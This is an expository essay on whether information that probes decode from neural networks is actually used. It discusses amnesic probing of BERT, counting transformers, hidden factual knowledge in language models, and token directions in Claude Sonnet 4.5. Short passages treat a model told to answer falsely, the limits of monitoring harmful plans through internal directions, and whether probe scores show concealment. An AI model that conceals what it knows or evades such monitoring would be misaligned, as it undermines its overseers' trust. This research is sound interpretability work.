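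Removing the direction that a probe had found for the bracket at the top of the stack also had a much smaller effect than masking attention. Yet the output depends on that bracket's type, and information from the last attention step can reach the output only through the activations at that position. The activations that remained must therefore still have identified the type. With 20 types to tell apart, the network may well spread this information over many directions. So removing a direction can have little effect even when the network is certainly using the information.

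### Amnesic probing

Several years earlier, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues had tested BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. They removed information about one grammatical property at a time from the activations just before the model chooses a word, then checked whether its predictions got worse.

A new probe can often recover a property after one removal, so Elazar and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its directions until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions to see how much damage any removal of that size would do. As another, they gave the model the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained its final step. If its accuracy recovers, the loss of the property itself can account for the damage.

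The table shows four of the six properties they tested, for text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
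| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT depends on part of speech at this point, but removing the phrase boundaries made its predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property worsened BERT's predictions, though six properties are too few to be conclusive. The phrase-boundary result is evidence against the decoder's dictum, since the boundaries are easy to decode here but don't contribute to BERT's predictions.

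Repeated removal can erase much more than the target property when that property has many labels. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the study in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The original method needed 765 projections to erase a finer set of 45 part-of-speech tags, although BERT has only 768 activations per word. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 14.6 percent, but the same number of random projections reduced it to 4.9 percent, so the fall is not evidence that BERT uses part of speech in particular.

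Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried a gentler method, mean projection. For each tag, it finds the difference between the average activations of words with that tag and those of all other words, then removes that direction, for a total of only 45 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65.4 percent, compared with 93.9 percent when they removed 45 random directions, and recovered fully when they restored the labels. BERT does use the tags, but the drop of about 29 points is far smaller than the 82-point drop in the original study.

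Even a direction that affects the output can mix information the model uses with information it ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. The model's output was sensitive to some of the features with large weights in the probe, but not to others. Removing features from the first group changed the output far more often than removing the same number from the second. The probe's weights alone did not distinguish the two groups.

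### States that matter although probes can barely read them

Decoding can also miss information that a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles in an image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and computes a list of activations for each patch at every layer. It also has a position that belongs to no patch, the *CLS token*, and the answer depends on the activations there.

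Huang and Chang ran a network on an image containing objects A and B, and on another containing only A. They then copied the activations for A's patch from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although the patch shows a single object in both images. Linear probes on object patches in those layers recovered the total count poorly. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

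Probes could also decode the count from the CLS token with more than 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still transferring information from the patches to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later transfers overwrite whatever a researcher copies into it. By the final layers, they suggest, the transfer is over and the count in the patches can no longer affect the answer. They call this explanation preliminary, and it rests on one trained network and 20 pairs of images.

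A state can affect the network's answer even when a probe can barely read the count from it, because copying moves everything in the state, while the probe tests only for an exact count in a single patch. In one test with four objects, copying the patch of one rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 and no further. The patch may contain only a rough sign that other objects are present, and the network could combine such signs from several patches. Huang and Chang also fitted the probes to only about 750 images, with 768 activations per patch. By Cover's formula, a linear probe of that size can fit almost any labels, so part of the low score on new images may be due to having too few examples.

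Probe results can also leave it unclear where in a network the information has its effect. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, Zhang and colleagues found that a probe along a single direction was informative throughout layers 0 to 15. Changing the activations along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, but the probe scores at that layer did not stand out.

### What a null result can hide

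Removing the information may change nothing because the network has a second copy, as with the heating controller. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that a probe may rely on one copy and the model on the other.

Tucker and colleagues found such redundancy in BERT. They estimated that, in a version trained to answer questions, the first 384 activations carried 3.9 bits of information about a word's depth in the grammatical tree, the other 384 carried 4.0 bits, and all 768 together also carried 4.0 bits. They then trained new probes with a random selection of activations hidden at each step, which forced the probes to use every copy of the information. Interventions with ordinary probes had given no sign that the model used grammar, but interventions with the new probes gave signs that it did.

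In the bracket study, Sharma and colleagues also trained four small transformers to choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject of a sentence. When they masked the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject, accuracy fell to chance in three of the networks. The fourth also carried information about the subject through its first layer, and it failed only when they masked this attention in both layers.

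Larger models can compensate after an intervention even if they had no finished copy beforehand. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one attention layer causes another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single attention heads in Pythia-1B. For many heads in later layers, the model partly compensated for the loss, but a small, noticeable change in the output remained. This repair is therefore more likely to make a used component look unimportant than to hide its role completely.

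The methods above remove only what a linear probe can find, so nonlinear traces of a property may also remain. For example, if a property is the XOR of two units, removing linear information leaves it intact, and a later layer could still compute it. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of such recovery when they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers. Probes on the later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

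The network may also use the information for inputs or predictions that the experiment didn't cover. Information about phrase boundaries did not contribute to BERT's predictions when it could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The boundary information mattered most in the middle layers.

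Depth in the bracket networks may be a similar case. The strings never nest beyond a fixed limit, so at that limit the next bracket must be a closing one. Anything that predicts this must track depth or something equivalent. Long-distance accuracy measures only whether the network gets closing brackets right, so it can't show whether the network also uses depth to predict when a bracket has to close.

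Positive results also need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues note that suddenly silencing one brain area in zebra finches disrupts song at once, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden disruption reflects the effect of the silencing on other circuits as well as the loss of the area's own contribution.

### Representation as information, as usable and as used

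Suppose better experiments confirmed that nothing in the bracket network responds to depth in its final activations. Whether the network would still represent depth depends on what "represent" means. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels and insist that a higher level is not more correct, because each serves different research.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. This definition is enough for studying what a layer preserves of its input, or whether it keeps everything a task requires and discards the rest. Researchers can study these questions without knowing what information the network uses. The final activations represent bracket depth in this sense, but so would any pattern from which someone could calculate the depth.

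Level 2 requires that the information be potentially useful for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. Linear decoding is the standard test of format. Work at this level explains how a system could do something, and why it needs intermediate stages that add no information but make existing information easier to read. Engineers can also use the information even if the system itself does not. Brain activity that reflects an intended movement without driving any muscle could control a robotic arm, and a probe might show that a language model has the correct answer to a question even though it gives a wrong one. However, results at this level depend on the researcher's assumptions about the system's tasks and about what it can decode.

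Level 3 requires that the state affect later processing or behaviour. It supports explanations of how a system actually produces its behaviour, including which internal state led to a particular mistake. For example, electrically stimulating an area of the human brain that responds to faces makes people see face-like images, and damage there impairs face recognition. Such effects are hard to establish in a brain, and they don't settle what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain triggers its strike at a small moving object, but they still disagree about whether the activity means "frog food" or "small moving object".

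At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and none did the reverse. This informal poll suggests that researchers often suspect more than their evidence can show.

### Should unused information count as explicit?

Kirsh's measure belongs mostly at Level 2 because it concerns how much computation a reader would need to extract the information. This is the main reason for calling unused information explicit, since information can be easy to extract even if nothing extracts it. The escape plan on the back of a hotel room's door shows the way out explicitly, even on nights when nobody looks at it. If explicitness required use, the plan would become explicit when a guest read it and stop being explicit when she looked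 away, although neither the plan nor her ability to read it had changed. Whether anybody is reading the plan is a separate fact, as Steiner's distinction between accessible and accessed content requires.

Requiring information to be in use now would also exclude information that becomes useful later. Baker and colleagues describe someone who memorises a phrase in a foreign language without understanding it. The stored pattern has almost no effect on how she responds to speakers of the language. Once she has learned the language, the same pattern lets her respond to what the phrase means. Similarly, engineers can retrain a network for a task that uses information its original task did not require.

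The case against calling depth explicit starts from the reason researchers want to know what is explicit in a network, which is to explain what the network does. If nothing responds to depth in the final activations, a complete account of how the network gets from those activations to its answers doesn't need to mention depth. Baker and colleagues argue similarly that information in a brain area that is in a decodable format but never reaches any other area plays no role in producing or explaining behaviour.

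If a merely possible reader were enough to make information explicit, the activation along any direction would be explicit. We would then learn little about the network by calling depth explicit.

The hotel example doesn't help with this objection, because its guests can read the plan. If builders had sealed the same plan inside a wall, it would be just as legible, but no one in the building could use it. So the relevant capacity is that of an actual reader with access to the vehicle. We therefore have to ask why a given piece of information is unused.

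### No route, an idle route, and a reader elsewhere

Some information in a network cannot reach any component that would use it. The counting transformer computes its answer from the CLS token alone, so after the last attention step, the activations for the object patches cannot affect the answer, however accurately they indicate the count. A researcher can decode the count from them with one weighted sum, but no further computation in the network can bring it to the answer. In Kirsh's terms, k is low for the researcher but has no finite value for the network.

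A physical connection to the next layer does not by itself give a direction a route, because a unit there responds to the direction only if the unit's weights point partly along it. Almost any set of weights does so slightly, so a researcher who claims that a direction has no route has to say how small a response counts as none.

A network can also have a route for using information but not use it on a particular occasion. Suppose a bracket network has a unit that reads depth and changes the prediction only when the string reaches its nesting limit. Removing depth at any other position would leave the output unchanged, but the unit and its weights would still be in place, and k would be low throughout. It is reasonable to call depth explicit for that unit even at positions where it doesn't affect the prediction. Removal experiments on strings that stay below the limit can't distinguish this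 network from one with no route for depth. Researchers would have to test strings that reach the limit or examine the weights for such a unit.

In a third kind of case, part of the network uses the information, but the experimenter has looked for that use in the wrong place. Sharma and colleagues' results on queries and keys suggest that the attention head reads the probe's directions, while the copy left in the final activations may have no further effect. If so, the information is explicit for the head, and the fact that it is useless to the output layer is not evidence against that. The same may be true of phrase boundaries in BERT, since they mattered more in the middle layers than just before the model predicted a word.

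Kirsh wrote in 2009 that tying explicit knowledge to explicit representation draws attention to the processing pathways by which stored information reaches an explicit representation. Where there is no such pathway, the system's knowledge remains to some degree implicit. On this view, the count in the final object patches is not explicit for the transformer, even though a probe decodes it almost perfectly. Kirsh's remark gives no reason to deny that a bracket network with a rarely active depth unit has explicit information about depth, because the pathway exists even when it is idle.

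"To some degree" fits information that needs further processing better than information with no pathway at all. A network that needs three more layers to work out a variable is some distance from having it explicitly. That description doesn't apply to the counting transformer, because no further processing will reach the count in those patches. Kirsh was also writing about what people know, where the relevant pathway leads to conscious thought. A network has no such obvious endpoint, so anyone who applies his remark to a network has to specify which part of the network the pathway should reach.

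## Correct answers a language model holds but does not give

When a language model answers questions, the obvious place for a piece of information to end up is the answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studies whether language models hold more factual knowledge than they express. In one of its examples, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, will most likely answer "BMW" when asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Yet a linear probe on the model's activations ranks "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer.

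### Knowledge as ranking

A single answer is a poor measure of what a model knows. Models build answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picking the likeliest token at each step can produce a wrong answer even when the correct answer as a whole is more probable. Gekhman and colleagues therefore score many possible answers and pair each correct one with each wrong one. For a given question and scoring method,

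K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A random ranking gives a K of about ½. They call knowledge perfect when K is 1.

Three of their scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability that the model produces the whole answer, and the second adjusts this for the answer's length. For the third, they give the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of an affirmative reply. For the fourth, they give the model the question and a proposed answer, and a probe estimates from one layer's activations whether the answer is correct.

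| Proposed maker of the B58 | Correct? | Model produces it | Model approves it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

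Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight. "Perfect knowledge" here means only that the probe ranks the correct answers above the wrong ones. It gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half, so with a cut-off at one half it would reject every answer.

### The size of the gap

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, musicians' record labels and products' makers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

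The probe had a higher average K than any output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, which would put the probe at 0.7 if the best output score had a K of 0.5. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. The best output score was always the model's approval of a proposed answer.

For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. Under stricter conditions, including a probability below 0.01 of producing the answer, the figure was 7.2 percent. Luck can't explain much of this, because there were often many wrong candidates to outrank. The spouse questions, for example, averaged more than 200 each.

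Taking the most likely token at each step gave correct answers to 21.2 percent of questions. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 percent, and to 32.0 percent when Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer where the samples lacked it. So for many questions, the model did not produce a correct answer that the probe would have scored highest.

This gap is less surprising given that recognising an answer often takes less work than finding it. Testing whether 89 divides 8,633 takes one division, while finding that factor took 24. The probe also reads activations that exist only after someone has supplied a candidate answer. In Kirsh's terms, judging a proposed answer and producing one differ in both vehicle and content, so the probe and the model's own production don't read the same vehicle. Comparing the probe with the model's approval is fairer,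 since both start from a proposed answer. Llama's gap is small largely because Llama is good at approving correct answers.

### What the probe may have learned for itself

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They removed questions that also appeared in the test and made sure that if a training question asked about Anna's husband, no test question had Anna as its answer. The probe can't have memorised the test facts, then. Halving the training questions barely changed its performance, which suggests that it relies on a fairly general sign of correctness.

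The correct training answers were the model's first choices, and the wrong ones came from sampling that favoured unlikely words. A probe could therefore learn to detect which answers the model is likely to give. But this shortcut would give a low rank to correct answers the model almost never produces, so it can't explain the 9 percent.

A probe could also use other shortcuts. A product's name often contains its maker's name, and a probe that had learned this would rank "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above the four wrong answers without any information about the bus. Gekhman and colleagues excluded questions that contain the full correct answer, but this question contains only "Volvo". A probe might also learn that spouses often have names from the same language. In such cases the rule would be in the probe's weights.

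The paper reports no control task that would measure this. One possible control is to test the fitted probe on invented products and people, which the model can't know anything about. If the probe still preferred makers whose names appear in the product's name, some of its success on real products would probably come from the same rule.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples, while the three output scores were not. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an advantage over every possible score based on output probabilities, but they tested only three. A fitted combination of those three might narrow the gap.

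### Taking a true/false probe apart

Even if the probe finds what the model has learned, the ranking results don't show that the model's answers depend on that information. The feature-removal experiments in *Decodability is Not Causality* tested for this dependence with a different probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. After an instruction to answer incorrectly, the model judged statements about cities, inventors and other topics as true or false. Given one true and one false statement, the probe scored the true one higher about 98 percent of the time. The model's own answers matched the facts for only 40 percent of statements. A model that knew the facts would have scored 0 percent by following the instruction perfectly and 100 percent by ignoring it.

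The features are 16,384 directions from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is, the probe's weighted sum is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe (the size of w·dᵢ) and, separately, by how strongly a tiny change in its activity would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

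Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 27 percent of the model's answers, and removing 16 flipped 13 percent. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. In five repetitions with 23 shared features, the averages were 10.5 percent for shared features, 5.9 percent for probe-only features and 1.0 percent for random ones. The difference between shared and probe-only features is therefore real in this experiment, but usually smaller than in the first results.

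The probe's direction does affect the model's answers, since removing all of it flipped 18.1 percent of them. Ranking features by alignment alone is misleading because it leaves out fᵢ, and a well-aligned feature contributes little if it is barely active. Removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6 percent of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features lowered accuracy from 40 to 33 percent, so it did not uncover correct answers behind the false ones. It changed 86 of the 710 "True" answers to "False", but only 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True". These features seem to push the model towards answering "True". The results cover only one layer, one autoencoder, and prompts that asked for incorrect answers.

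### Finding what a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for any representation that a model is ready to put into words, rather than choosing a property in advance. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their own company, Anthropic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the work was inspired by a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

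They calculate how a tiny change in one layer's activations would change the activations of the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They then average the result over a thousand texts, which gives a matrix J. A second matrix, W, is the model's own and turns last-layer activations into scores for every token in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, the method reads a layer's activations h as

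token scores = W J h

Each row of WJ is therefore a direction that corresponds to one token. Moving the activations along it makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later. The effect is averaged over texts, since a direction might lead to a particular word in one text only because of what that text is about. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

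The directions can reveal intermediate steps that do not appear in the model's output. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

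Different processes can also use the same direction. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked worst for numbers, perhaps because the model does arithmetic with small numbers in some other format.

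To check whether the token directions are special, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each concept without using them, then split it into a combination of token directions and a remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the token-direction part put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder, although the token-direction part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variation. This difference is partly built in, since they chose the directions for their effect on words. The results for unstated middle steps are more informative. Swapping the token-direction part succeeded in 61 percent of those trials and swapping the remainder in 28 percent, but the remainder's rate fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the relevant token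 directions fixed.

### Naming a language and writing in it

A model can use information for one task while being unable to use the same copy for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" along the token directions. When asked, the model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence, even though "Spanish" had been about equally active in every task before the swap. The results were similar for all eight passages.

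The researchers made the swap only at the words of the question, so the model may have used the unaltered passage to continue in Spanish. It could also have used the passage to name the language, but its answer followed the swap. Naming the language and continuing in it therefore depend on different vehicles, each easy for its own reader to use.

The width of a line of text shows the separation more clearly. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke the line at about the right place, but no number words were active along the token directions. When asked how many characters the line had, it answered 46, and number words were active at twenty positions. Changing the forties to the sixties along those directions changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked which letter the number starts with, the same change turned its answer from "F" to "S". The change did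 not affect where the model broke the line, as one would expect if line breaking uses another format.

By Kirsh's measure, the width is explicit for the process that breaks lines. The process that answers questions needs further computation to use it, which the model performs if the prompt asks for the width. In early vision, by contrast, people can't report which eye saw a flash even when asked clearly. Information along the token directions also has a wide variety of uses, which is Clark's second dimension, whereas the width used for line breaks may serve only one purpose.

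Gurnee and colleagues consider their method incomplete. It has directions only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. The researchers can't make sense of some readings, and they don't know whether the first third of the layers yields no meaningful readings because of how the model works or because the method fails there. They also can't predict which tasks will depend on these directions, and a well-practised behaviour might bypass them, so they don't claim that monitoring the directions would reveal every harmful plan.

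### Knowing relative to a task

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo proposed a way to describe such cases in 2021. According to Drayson's *The psychology of implicit knowledge*, they argued that we can attribute knowledge relative to a task, context or purpose. Someone may have information available for guiding some of her behaviour but not for verbal report. Drayson adds that they make no claim about the mechanisms that make information accessible in some conditions and not others. The experiments with token directions identify part of such a mechanism for line width.

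On this proposal, Gemma doesn't have the information about who made the B58 when asked to name the company, but partly has it when asked to judge a suggested answer. It approves "Volvo Buses" more strongly than "BMW", but only as strongly as "BMW Group". The model can lack the information for one task and partly have it for the other, so we don't have to decide which task shows what it really knows.

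Kirsh's formula already includes a reader, but the prompt also matters because it can change the vehicle that carries the information. Number words become active when someone asks the model for the width, so a researcher who looks for them while the model is writing ordinary text won't find them. A claim about what is explicit in a language model therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the reader.

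Some limit on prompts is necessary because a model can repeat almost any fact that the prompt has just stated, and if such prompts were allowed, it would count as knowing nearly everything. A prompt that proposes an answer comes close to stating the fact. Gekhman and colleagues were therefore right to count how often the correct answer scores higher than the wrong ones, which gives a model that approves every suggestion equally a K of 0.

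A probe is not a task in Elga and Rayo's sense, because nothing the model does depends on the probe's output. If the model never produces the right answer and rejects it when asked, a probe that ranks that answer first shows only that the information can be recovered from the model's activations. If engineers use the probe to choose among the model's answers, the combined system has access to information that the model alone lacked for this task.

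The relevant sense of "knows" depends on why someone is asking. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answers needs to know how it answers ordinary questions, while an engineer trying to improve those answers has reason to care about what a probe can recover.

A high probe score does not establish that a model is concealing the correct answer. The score fits a failure to produce the answer equally well, and Gekhman and colleagues compare their most extreme cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. To show concealment, a researcher would have to find that the correct answer was available to the process that chose the reply and caused that process to choose a different one.
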